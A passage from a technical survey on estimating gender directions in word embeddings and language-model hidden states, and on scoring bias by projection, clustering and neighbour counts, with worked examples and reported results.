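| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 63.3% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

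With logistic regression, a name's projection onto g predicts gender about as well as the full vector in Llama-3.1-8B. In Mistral-7B, the projection scores six points lower than the full vector, so some of the information about the gender of names in Mistral's vectors seems to lie outside g. The projection still does much better there than a random direction.

In OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, the classifier is more accurate with the projection than with the full vector. The projection is computed from the full vector, so it can't contain more information. The full-vector classifier probably overfits, because with thousands of coordinates and only about 330 training names it can fit accidents of the training set. A classifier that uses a single number can hardly do this. The full-vector accuracy is therefore not an upper limit, and the tie in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't prove that g contains all the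 gender information, since a classifier trained on many more names might get more out of the full vector.

An and colleagues suspected from the explained variance that Mistral-7B needs two components to capture gender, but the average of the two did no better than chance. This is a poor test because the sign of each component is arbitrary, so averaging them may cancel gender information instead of combining it. Giving the classifier both projections as separate inputs would avoid the problem.

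Many names are used for both sexes, so An and colleagues also tested whether the gender direction captures how strongly a name is associated with one gender. A name's projection onto this direction correlated with the percentage of its bearers who are female and with the probability that the model answers "female" when asked about the name.

### Other ways to estimate the direction

Several other estimators are in use. Each produces a vector that the analyst then scales to length 1.

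| Estimator | Formula | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Single difference | she − he | A quick check |
| Top component of pairs | Top eigenvector of Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ | A short list of matched pairs |
| Difference of means | Mean of female vectors − mean of male vectors | Groups of words or sentences without partners |
| Linear classifier | The weights w in the rule "female if w · x + b > 0" | Predicting gender from many labelled examples |
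| DensRay | The unit vector q that maximises Σ (q · (a − b))² over opposite-gender words a and b, minus the same sum over same-gender words | Groups without partners |
| Probability-weighted mean difference | F/‖F‖ − M/‖M‖, with F and M as explained below | Following a model's own answers, without labels |

For matched pairs, the difference of means is d̄, and it is close to the top component if the pairs' differences point in similar directions. The two can differ a lot if one difference is unusually long. Suppose that three pairs have the difference (1, 0) and a fourth, whose words differ mainly in something other than gender, has (0, 2). The difference of means points along (0.83, 0.55). PCA sums the squared lengths, which gives 3 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so the top component is (0, 1), the direction of the fourth pair. Scaling every difference to length 1 first changes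 the top component to (1, 0) and the direction of the difference of means to (0.95, 0.32). Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled the differences this way for their variance chart, but Responsibly scales only the word vectors.

A linear classifier's direction can differ from the difference of means because the classifier also uses correlations between coordinates to separate the genders. Suppose female and male words differ on average only in their first coordinate, but within each gender the two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear rule uses the second coordinate to cancel some of the irrelevant variation in the first, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is (0.78, −0.62). A gender-neutral word at (0, 1) then scores −0.62, on the male side, although the genders don't differ on average in the second coordinate. Projecting the word onto the difference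 of means gives 0. The classifier's tilt improves predictions for words like those in the training set, but it can produce spurious bias scores for other words.

A classifier needs far more data than PCA on pairs. With 20 words in 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups of words, even if the labels are random. Klein and colleagues trained their support vector machine on thousands of contextual embeddings of gendered words.

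*Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (Liang, Dufter and Schütze) applies DensRay to BERT and compares it with a shortcut that takes the first principal component of the gendered words' vectors, without pairing them. The shortcut works only if gender is the largest difference among those words, and the paper gives an artificial example in which it isn't. DensRay avoids this problem by using the gender labels. The paper uses equal numbers of female and male samples and gives equal weight to the sums over same-gender and opposite-gender pairs, so the squared terms cancel. This leaves a quantity proportional to the squared projection of the difference of means on the candidate direction q, so DensRay returns the difference of means. The two directions can differ only if the groups or the weights are unequal.

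The weighted method of Cyberey and colleagues labels prompts using the model's answer probabilities. For each prompt, s is the probability of a female answer minus that of a male one. Prompts with s above 0.05 count as female, those below −0.05 as male and the rest as neutral. F is the weighted average Σ s(h − h₀)/Σ s over the female prompts, where h is the hidden state of the prompt's last token and h₀ is the average h for neutral prompts. M is the same average over the male prompts. The weighting gives more influence to prompts with a strongly gendered answer. The method scales F and M to length 1 before taking their difference; without this scaling, h₀ would cancel out.

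On new prompts, projections on this direction correlated with s at 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.84 for the difference of means. In Qwen-7B the correlations were 0.88 and 0.69, and in two of the eight models the methods tied. Part of the advantage is expected, because the method weights prompts by s and the test then compares projections with s. The method is a sensible choice for studying why a model answers as it does, but gender pairs are a more direct starting point for scoring occupations independently of any answer.

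### Whether gender is a single direction

All of these estimators return a straight line, even if a model represents gender in a more complicated way. Klein and colleagues found that gender is spread over many dimensions of their Dutch BERT, which is consistent with a single line because one direction can have a small component in each of the 768 coordinates. A stronger objection is that many different directions carry gender information. Iterative nullspace projection is based on this idea. It repeatedly trains a gender classifier and removes the direction the classifier used.

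Vargas and Cotterell tested whether a curved version of the method would capture more gender information. They used kernels, functions that compute dot products as if the vectors had been mapped into a space with more dimensions. A flat subspace of that larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one. They subtracted the pair midpoints in the larger space, ran PCA there, removed the top components and measured how much gender information was left.

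Vargas and Cotterell compared two ways of removing the gender subspace from word embeddings, a linear method and one that uses a radial basis function kernel. In word2vec, a support vector machine told male-leaning from female-leaning words with 97.4% accuracy before removal, 70.2% after the linear method and 71.6% after the kernel method. In GloVe, the figures were 97.8%, 75.7% and 75.4%. The WEAT effect size for career and family words in word2vec fell from 1.62 to 1.33 with the linear method and 1.32 with the kernel method. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption.

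The experiment is weak confirmation. Chance accuracy is 50%, so both versions left a good deal of gender information behind, and this information lies outside both the linear subspace and the curved one. The experiment shows that these particular kernels capture no more than PCA does. Vargas and Cotterell say that another nonlinear technique might work better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) cites doubts about the underlying PCA method and builds its own nonlinear version on a different method.

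In contextual models, each layer needs its own gender direction. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria, 2021) used two versions of a text, one full of female words and one with their male counterparts, and ran PCA on the differences between matching tokens at each layer. It then placed a threshold on each component and measured how well this separated 404 female words from 595 male ones. The first component separated the words well at every layer, but in the middle layers the second did just as well.

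Two directions at right angles can both separate the genders if female words tend to lie on one side along each and male words on the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the second component in the middle layers resembled the first component of BERT's input layer, so they judged that it added little new information and kept one direction per layer. Liang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion because removing more than one dimension from BERT harmed the model's performance without further reducing the measured bias. One direction per layer may be enough for scoring words, but it isn't enough to show that gender is absent from the vectors, because another direction may still separate the genders.

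Newer models give mixed evidence on whether a single direction captures gender. In the name test, the second component beat a random direction by less than four points in two of the four models and not at all in the other two, which favours a single direction. The correlations that Cyberey and colleagues report also favour one, at least for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was 0.98, so the projection accounts for 96% of the variation in the model's answers about gender. In Llama-2-13B it was 0.85, which leaves 28% unexplained. Cyberey and colleagues assumed one dimension and did not test whether a second would help.

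*It's How You Ask* provides evidence against a single direction for everything associated with gender. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, probes for the gender of the name at the end of a message and probes for gender-associated wording both did best at layer 5. But the wording probes were more than 97.5% accurate whether the name was female or male, which suggests that the model represents the two largely independently, in nearly orthogonal subspaces. This is inferred from the probes' accuracy rather than from a measured angle, and a style of writing associated with women is different from a reference to a woman. Still, a direction estimated from "she" and "he" could miss the wording entirely.

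A similar gap may affect the Dutch results on occupations. Klein and colleagues estimated their direction from gendered words and found that a sentence such as "The woman is a plumber" often did not move the vector for "plumber" to the female side. They limit this conclusion to the direction they probed. The vector for "plumber" might encode the person's gender along some other direction. Training a classifier on the occupation vectors could test this.

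## Scoring words by their projection on the gender direction

A word's gender score is the signed projection of its vector, scaled to length 1, onto the gender direction g. This is the cosine cos(w, g) = (w · g)/‖w‖. Here, a positive score means the word lies toward the female end of the direction.

### Direct bias and what it hides

To score a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues average over a set N of gender-neutral words:

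DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to the size of its cosine with g. With c = 2, a word with a cosine of 0.2 counts a hundred times as much as one with 0.02, so a few strongly gendered words dominate the score. With c = 0, every word with a nonzero cosine counts as 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. But noise gives every real vector some component along g, so every real embedding scores 1 with c = 0. Counting the words whose cosines exceed a chosen size is a more practical strict test.

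Direct bias uses absolute values, so it doesn't show which way the words lean. Four occupations with cosines of +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 have a direct bias of 0.1, and so do four occupations that all score +0.1. *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022) measured the direct bias of words related to depression, such as "anxiety". It was 0.04 in both word2vec and Clinical-BERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes, but the words leaned female in word2vec and male in Clinical-BERT.

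*The SAME score* (2022) proposes two further measures, the mean of the word-level scores, called skew, and their standard deviation, called stereotype. These distinguish the two lists of occupations when calculated from signed projections. The first list has a skew of 0 and a stereotype of 0.1, and the second has a skew of 0.1 and a stereotype of 0.

### Agreement with human judgements

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words in word2vec onto the difference between "she" and "he" alone, then compared the projections with their crowd workers' stereotype ratings. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.51. This is moderate, with one ranking accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the other. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" projected furthest toward "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest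 toward "he".

The projections in word2vec, trained on news, also agreed with those in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, with a correlation of 0.81. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the stereotypes do not come from one program or one collection of text. However, two embeddings can also agree because they share an artefact. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini and Fernandez Slezak, 2023) found that the skip-gram version of word2vec and GloVe both tend to score frequent words as male. This tendency remained after the words of the training text were shuffled at random, which destroys every real association. An occupation that is common in both news and web text could therefore lean male in both embeddings because of its frequency alone.

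Projections do worse on some other kinds of word. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 animal names that state a sex, such as "lioness", and 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory lists as desirable in men or in women. They checked how often several scoring methods, including projection, gave each word the expected gender. The average agreement (kappa) for a method and word list was between 0.17 and 0.42. Results were poorer for the traits, where some gender pairs did worse than chance. The projection of a single word is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype, even if projections track stereotypes across a long list of occupations.

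### The chance level

For 327 occupations in word2vec, Bolukbasi and colleagues report a direct bias of 0.08 with c = 1, and say this confirms that many occupations have a substantial component along the gender direction. Whether 0.08 is large depends on how it compares with the chance level, which is about 0.8/√d in d dimensions. The calculation of this chance level is not from any of the papers discussed here.

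1. Take a random unit vector u in d dimensions. All directions are equally likely, so g can be the first axis, and the cosine of u with g is then the first coordinate, u₁.
2. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The average of u₁ is 0, which makes its standard deviation 1/√d.
3. In high dimensions u₁ is almost normally distributed. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected absolute cosine is about √(2/(πd)).

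| Dimensions | Expected direct bias of random vectors |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.113 |
| 300 | 0.046 |
| 768 | 0.029 |
| 1,024 | 0.025 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 |

Word2vec's score of 0.08 is 1.7 times the chance level of 0.046 for vectors with 300 dimensions. The average over 327 independent random vectors would rarely differ from 0.046 by more than 0.004. Occupation vectors are not independent, because they share topics, but 0.08 is still well above chance.

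Ordinary words in word2vec have projections on the gender direction close to those expected by chance. For 48,088 common words, Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference between each word's cosines with the two members of a gender pair. Over ten pairs, these differences had a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 0.053, which implies an average absolute difference of 0.042. Dividing the difference by the distance between the pair's two unit vectors gives the projection. For pairs whose members have a cosine between 0.6 and 0.75, the average absolute projection is 0.047 to 0.060.

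Ranking models with different numbers of dimensions by their raw scores can mislead, because their chance levels differ. A score of 0.05 in a 300-dimensional embedding seems to show more bias than 0.04 in a 1,024-dimensional one, but the first is barely above chance and the second is 1.6 times chance. Among the depression scores, the 0.04 in word2vec is slightly below chance, while the same score in Clinical-BERT, which has 768 dimensions, is 1.4 times chance. Sogancioglu and Kaya warn against comparing static and contextual embeddings directly, yet they note that contextual ones score lower, as earlier studies had found. At least part of that gap comes from the number of dimensions, and comparisons of ELMo with word2vec have the same problem.

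*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) calls direct bias comparable between models in the sense that it ranges from 0 to 1 in every embedding. It does have this range, but its chance level can still differ between embeddings.

They also prove that a direct bias of 0 does not guarantee that words are unbiased. If two gender pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), their first principal component is (0, 1). A word at (1, 0) then scores 0, although it is closer to the female word in both pairs. A word at (0, 1) scores 1, although it is closer to the female word in one pair and, by the same amount, to the male word in the other. Similarly, when Schröder and colleagues used 25 gender pairs in BERT, the first component mostly followed two pairs that differed from all the others. Anyone reporting direct bias should therefore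 check the cosine of g with each pair's difference.

A simple baseline is to draw 1,000 random directions, compute the direct bias of the same words along each, and report where the score for g falls among them. Even when that score is at chance level, nearly all the words can lean toward the same gender, so the signed mean needs the same comparison.

### The narrow cone

The formula for the chance level assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions, but hidden states lie in a narrow cone, where even unrelated words have high cosines. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports such a cone in almost every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports an average cosine between random tokens of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2, compared with 0.13 in word2vec.

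The width of the cone varies a lot among newer models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between different prompts is about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and 0.8 in Pythia. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models.

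To see how this affects direct bias, write each hidden state as w = m + r, where m is the average over many words and r is what is specific to the word. The score is then (m · g + r · g)/‖w‖. Suppose m has length 3, and r has length 1 and is perpendicular to m. Then ‖w‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16, and two unrelated words have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Let r · g be +0.3 for "nurse" and −0.3 for "engineer".

If m is at right angles to g, "nurse" scores +0.095 and "engineer" scores −0.095, so the cone has shrunk both leans to a third of their size. If m has a cosine of 0.1 with g, then m · g = 0.3, and "nurse" scores 0.19 and "engineer" 0. Direct bias is 0.095 in both cases, but in the second it comes entirely from "nurse", and "engineer" looks neutral.

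Centring the vectors corrects this. The analyst estimates m from a large sample of ordinary text at the same layer and subtracts it from every vector before scaling the vectors to length 1 and estimating g. In the example, this restores the scores of +0.3 and −0.3. Ethayarajh instead subtracts the average cosine of random words, layer by layer. This is suitable for measuring the similarity between two words, but it does not correct the shrinkage or the shift in a projection on g.

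Centring may not be enough, because a few coordinates can dominate the cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the next-to-last layer of BERT, after they removed a single coordinate, the new similarities explained under 5% of the variance in the old ones. These coordinates correlated strongly with token position and punctuation, and they dominated the model's predictions less than they dominated the cosine. If g has a large component along one of them, a "gender" score may partly measure the word's position in the sentence. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity.

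*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks for a cone using the average cosine over 10,000 random pairs and the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. Both checks work equally well here. If all vectors are equally long, the average cosine is roughly the square of the length ratio, so a ratio of 0.95 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.90. The check should cover each layer separately, because differences in average cosine alone could change raw direct bias between layers. In Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the average cosine jumps in the second layer, then falls, stays fairly level through the middle and rises again towards the end.

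The analyst also has to measure the random baseline in the model itself. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers of a Llama model add to its 4,096-dimensional hidden state. For different tokens, the cosines between these vectors had a standard deviation of 0.033. Evenly spread vectors would give 0.016, so a threshold based on that assumption would have been about half what it should be. To get a baseline for direct bias, the analyst can form ten random word pairs, put them through the same procedure as the gender pairs, score the occupations on the resulting direction, and repeat this many times.

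These problems make it hard to compare models of different sizes. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Contextualized Embeddings*, Katsarou, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Shanahan (2022) scored nine occupations in three sizes of the model T5, with 512, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. They put each occupation into 149 sentences and plotted all 149 signed projections instead of their average. The distributions for "nurse" and "receptionist" moved further from those for "engineer" and "programmer" as the model grew, and they concluded that larger models have more gender bias. The chance level can't explain this result, because it falls as the number of dimensions rises. The cone could explain it if it is wider in the larger models, since a wider cone shrinks the projections less.

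### Indirect bias

Gender can also affect how similar two gender-neutral words are to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias and measure it by removing the gender direction and checking how much of the similarity disappears. For unit vectors w and v, let w⊥ = w − (w · g)g be what remains of w without its gender component, and define v⊥ in the same way. Then

β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥)/(‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

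For example, let g = (1, 0, 0), w = (0.5, 0.866, 0) and v = (0.5, 0, 0.866). The similarity w · v is 0.25. Removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.866, 0) and (0, 0, 0.866), whose cosine is 0. So β = (0.25 − 0)/0.25 = 1, and all of the similarity comes from gender. If v is (0.5, 0.612, 0.612) instead, the similarity is 0.78 and the cosine without gender is 0.71, so β is 0.09.

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "softball" and "football". The occupations closest to the softball end included "receptionist", "bookkeeper" and "pitcher", a softball position. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity to "softball" for "receptionist", 20% for "bookkeeper" and −1% for "pitcher". At the football end, the share was 42% for "maestro" and 2% for "footballer".

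β has no fixed range, although these figures look like percentages. If w is (0.5, 0.866, 0) and v is (−0.5, 0.866, 0), the words lean in opposite gender directions. Their similarity is 0.5 with the gender component included and 1 with it removed, so β is −1. When w · v is close to 0, β can take very large values of either sign, so it is only useful for words that are clearly similar. When the embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the shared vector m makes all words similar, and β is small even if gender accounts for most of what two particular words have in common beyond m. Centring helps here as well. β can also understate indirect bias because it counts gender information outside g as non-gender similarity.

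### Keeping the length of the vectors

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, object to using cosines at all. Their argument concerns word2vec and GloVe, which are in effect trained to approximate a table of how often words occur near each other. In such an embedding, a word w has no gender association in the text if w · she = w · he. The cosine also divides by the lengths of "she" and "he", and length depends on frequency. Suppose both dot products are 2, w has length 5, and the pronouns have lengths 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.10 and 0.08, so w appears to lean towards one gender only because one pronoun is more frequent.

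Their second objection to WEAT is that, with a single word in each set, its effect size is always +2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. The sign can also depend on the choice of attribute words. "Door" comes out as more male than "curtain" with "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female with "man" and "woman".

The relational inner product association (RIPA) is an alternative to the cosine that scores a word as w · b. The direction b is computed from gender pairs in the same way as g, but without first scaling the word vectors to length 1. The score can range from −‖w‖ to ‖w‖. For the same direction, RIPA equals the cosine times ‖w‖, so the two have the same sign. A word's score can change sign between the two measures only if scaling the pairs' word vectors changes the direction.

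RIPA's main attraction is its interpretation. If word2vec reproduced its table perfectly, the RIPA of w for a pair (x, y) would be proportional to log[p(w|x)/p(w|y)], which compares how often w occurs near x and near y. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to compare the scores in word2vec embeddings trained on Wikipedia with the associations in the text itself.

| Words | Average absolute association in the text | In the embedding |
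|---|---|---|
| 164 gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 with a gender stereotype | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 random neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The embedding strengthened the gender association of stereotyped words and left that of neutral words about the same. The female association of "nurse", for example, was 0.190 in the text and 1.047 in the embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to indirect similarity, meaning that two words get similar vectors if they occur near the same other words, even if they seldom occur together. The figures for the text depend on two estimated constants, but an error in these would affect neutral words too. The selection of the stereotyped words is a bigger worry, because they came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with another word2vec embedding, and this favours words that are strongly gendered in embeddings.

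Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that the choice of gender pair hardly affects RIPA, provided that the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, RIPA was no more stable than the cosine score across ten pairs. This result does not contradict the argument, because real pairs do not meet its condition, but it leaves RIPA with no practical advantage in stability. Du and colleagues compared three scoring rules and found that RIPA and the cosine score correlated most strongly with each other. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) uses RIPA with every pair and reports each word's minimum, median and maximum score, which at least shows how much the scores vary.

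Word frequency is a problem, as Ethayarajh and colleagues argue, but keeping the vectors' original lengths may not solve it. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until the word was rare, then retrained the embeddings. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" then had more female cosine scores than "hostess". Frequency also distorted similarities based on straight-line distance, which does not divide by length, though the paper did not test RIPA.

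A more basic problem is that both scores can change while the model's predictions stay the same. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that in some linear models the cosines between learned vectors are arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts from dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every context vector leaves the predictions the same, but changes the cosines and dot products between words. RIPA avoids this problem only by assuming that each word's context vector is a fixed multiple of its word vector.

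RIPA's link to word counts does not carry over to the hidden states of large language models, which do not come from approximating a table of those counts. Frequency may still matter there. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines in BERT understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements. For hidden states, the analyst can centre the vectors, project them on g and divide by the standard deviation of the projections of random words that match the occupations in frequency. At any width or layer, a score of 2 then means that the word lies two standard deviations from the average word, towards the female side.

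## Clustering words and counting gendered neighbours

Projecting words onto the gender direction does not measure how close they are to each other. Gonen and Goldberg designed two measures of this closeness and used them to test debiasing methods that remove each word's component along the gender direction. Such a method reduces direct bias to zero, so "nurse" ends up no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg argue that this mostly hides the bias, because "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which carry the same stereotype.

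Removing the gender direction leaves most distances between words nearly the same, because most words have small projections onto it. If w, v and the gender direction g are unit vectors, removing g changes the dot product of w and v from w · v to w · v − (w · g)(v · g). For example, if "nurse" has a projection of 0.25, "receptionist" has 0.30, and their cosine is 0.60, the correction subtracts 0.075, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 gives a cosine of 0.57. If "engineer" has a projection of −0.25 and a cosine of 0.20 with "nurse", that cosine rises to 0.28. Some pairs change much more, such as "softball" and "receptionist", where gender accounted for 67% of the similarity.

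Gonen and Goldberg examined two debiased embeddings. Hard-Debiased is word2vec modified by Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure, which sets the projection of every gender-neutral word onto the gender direction to zero and makes the two words in each gendered pair equally distant from every neutral word. GN-GloVe is a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018. Its training objective pushes gender information into the last coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop.

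### The clustering test

1. Take the 50,000 most frequent words. Drop those with capitals, digits or punctuation, those longer than 20 characters, and those on a list of gendered words such as "mother". This left 26,189 words for Hard-Debiased and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.
2. Project each word on "he" minus "she" in the original embedding, so that positive scores mean male. For GN-GloVe, the original is a standard GloVe trained on the same text.
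3. Label the 500 words with the highest scores male and the 500 with the lowest scores female.
4. Look up the same 1,000 words in the debiased embedding and run k-means with k = 2.
5. Compute the share of words whose cluster matches their label.

The two clusters can be labelled male and female in two ways, and the score in step 5 uses the one that matches more words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, write the score as max(a, 1 − a), where a is the share of words that match under one labelling, so it cannot fall below 50%. If n words are assigned to the clusters at random, the score averages about 0.5 + 0.4/√n, which is 52.8% for 200 words.

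A low score doesn't always mean that male and female words are mixed. If k-means puts 100 words in one cluster and 900 in the other, the score can't exceed 60%, even if all 100 are female. The analyst should therefore report the cluster sizes. The result also depends on where k-means places its first centres, so it is best to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the solution with the tightest clusters.

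Some papers report the V-measure instead, which is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the labels and 1 if they match exactly. It falls faster than accuracy. With two clusters of equal size, an accuracy of 92.5% corresponds to a V-measure of about 0.62, and 79% to about 0.26.

### The neighbour count

The second measure gives every word its own score.

1. Label all words in the vocabulary male or female by their projection in the original embedding.
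2. Find the 100 nearest neighbours of each target word in the debiased embedding.
3. Count the male-labelled words among them.
4. Correlate these counts with the target words' original projections.

The following made-up example uses ten neighbours instead of 100 and compares two debiasing methods, A and B.

| Occupation | Original projection (male positive) | Male neighbours before | After method A | After method B |
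|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| librarian | −0.1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| lawyer | +0.1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| engineer | +0.3 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation with projection | | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The neighbours of "nurse" are 10% male before debiasing, 20% after method A and 40% after method B. Method B leaves every occupation with a nearly even mix, but its correlation is higher than method A's because a correlation measures how closely the counts follow the projections, not how far they are from an even split. Reports should therefore also give the counts or their average distance from an even split, which is 3 before debiasing, 2 after method A and 0.5 after method B.

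Zhang and colleagues use a signed version of the score: female neighbours minus male neighbours, divided by 100. Over common words in the original word2vec, this score had a standard deviation of 0.431. If male and female labels were assigned at random in equal numbers, the standard deviation would be 0.1. A word one standard deviation from zero has about 72 neighbours of one gender and 28 of the other, so lopsided neighbourhoods are normal for words of every kind.

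With this score, fewer than 15% of occupations kept the same direction across all ten gender pairs, compared with about a quarter for projection. It also failed on some easy cases, scoring "bull" as female with the pair woman–man. But it was more consistent than projection between a word and its plural or capitalised form, probably because the two forms share many neighbours. Du and colleagues found it about as stable as projection when they retrained the embedding with a new random seed.

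### Results for the two debiased embeddings

| Measure | word2vec | Hard-Debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster accuracy, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

For the last row, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the largest original projections, trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. All four measures fell after debiasing, but none came close to its chance level. GN-GloVe has less gender information left than the other debiased embedding by the clustering measure, but more by the other three.

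Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests on the debiased embeddings. They used first names to represent the two genders because the debiasing methods already deal with words like "girl" and "brother".

| WEAT test | p-value, Hard-Debiased | p-value, GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

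All six associations are significant at the 5% level. Each word set has eight words, so the sixteen target words can be divided into equal halves in 12,870 ways. A p-value of 0.000077 corresponds to one of these divisions.

These p-values indicate that associations remain but don't measure their strength. Wang and colleagues give effect sizes for word2vec before and after the same debiasing. The effect size roughly halved for science and arts, from 1.57 to 0.83, but fell only slightly for career and family, from 1.89 to 1.80. For mathematics and arts, it fell from 1.82 to 1.57.

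### Circular word selection

The scores of 99.9% and 100% before debiasing are almost no evidence about gender, because the way the words were selected nearly guarantees them. Suppose an analyst had 26,189 vectors that pointed in random directions and contained no information, picked any direction, and kept the 500 vectors at each end. The chosen vectors would have about six times as much variance along that direction as along any other. K-means tends to split data where the variance is largest, so its two clusters would match the labels almost perfectly.

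If a neighbour v has a cosine of 0.6 with a word w, its projection on the gender direction g is 0.6 times w's projection plus an unrelated remainder. If w's projection is 0.2, the projections of such neighbours therefore average about 0.12. In 300 dimensions the remainder is usually smaller than 0.12, so nearly all the neighbours share w's gender label even if the embedding has no topical structure.

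Removing g from the random vectors would remove all of this and lower cluster accuracy to about 51%, so the figures after debiasing are the informative ones. Cluster accuracy on the debiased word vectors is 92.5%, which shows that the rest of each vector contains much that correlates with the word's original projection.

High accuracy before debiasing is common but not guaranteed in real embeddings, because other differences between the words can be larger than the one used to select them. In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), two embeddings scored 100% and 99.9% both before and after Hard-Debias, while a third, made with the program FastText, scored 61.1% before and 60.5% after. K-means may have split the FastText words by something other than gender, so the 61.1% doesn't show that this embedding is nearly unbiased.

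*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) partly avoids the circularity. It uses 23 family-related word pairs from a separate analogy test to choose its test words, instead of the pairs that define the direction the debiasing removes. It still selects words by their position in the original embedding.

### Gender or topic

The extreme words in the 2019 experiment suggest what else k-means could have found. Those at the male end include "rookie", "journeyman", "teammates", "training_camp" and "knee_surgery", which come from sports reports. Those at the female end include "bra", "burqa", "petite" and "sew", which have to do with clothes. (They also include "mums" and "breastfeeding", which are arguably gendered by definition and slipped through the filter.)

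Suppose that 90% of the male-labelled words are about sport, 90% of the female-labelled words are about clothing, and the difference between these topics is the largest one in the vectors. K-means will separate sport from clothing and score 90% against the gender labels. Removing the gender direction won't change that score, because the clusters don't depend on it. If both topics were equally common under both labels, k-means would score 50%, even if the vectors also contained a smaller gender difference.

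Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, raise the possibility that the groups reflect types of occupation that happen to coincide with gender stereotypes, and conclude that the 2019 results are not evidence against cosine-based measures. They also consider whether the debiasing was incomplete. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removing a subspace debiases word2vec and GloVe vectors under certain conditions, but only with respect to the word pairs that define the subspace, so gender associations that other pairs would reveal can survive.

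A debiasing method by Hall Maudslay and colleagues also helps to separate these explanations, because it changes the training text instead of the vectors. In a random half of the documents, they swapped gendered words with their counterparts. They also swapped first names in those documents, using 2,500 pairs of male and female names matched by frequency and by how strongly each name is associated with one gender. They then trained word2vec on the resulting text. "He" and "she" occur about equally often with sport and with clothing in such a text, so gendered words should no longer make the vectors for the two topics differ.

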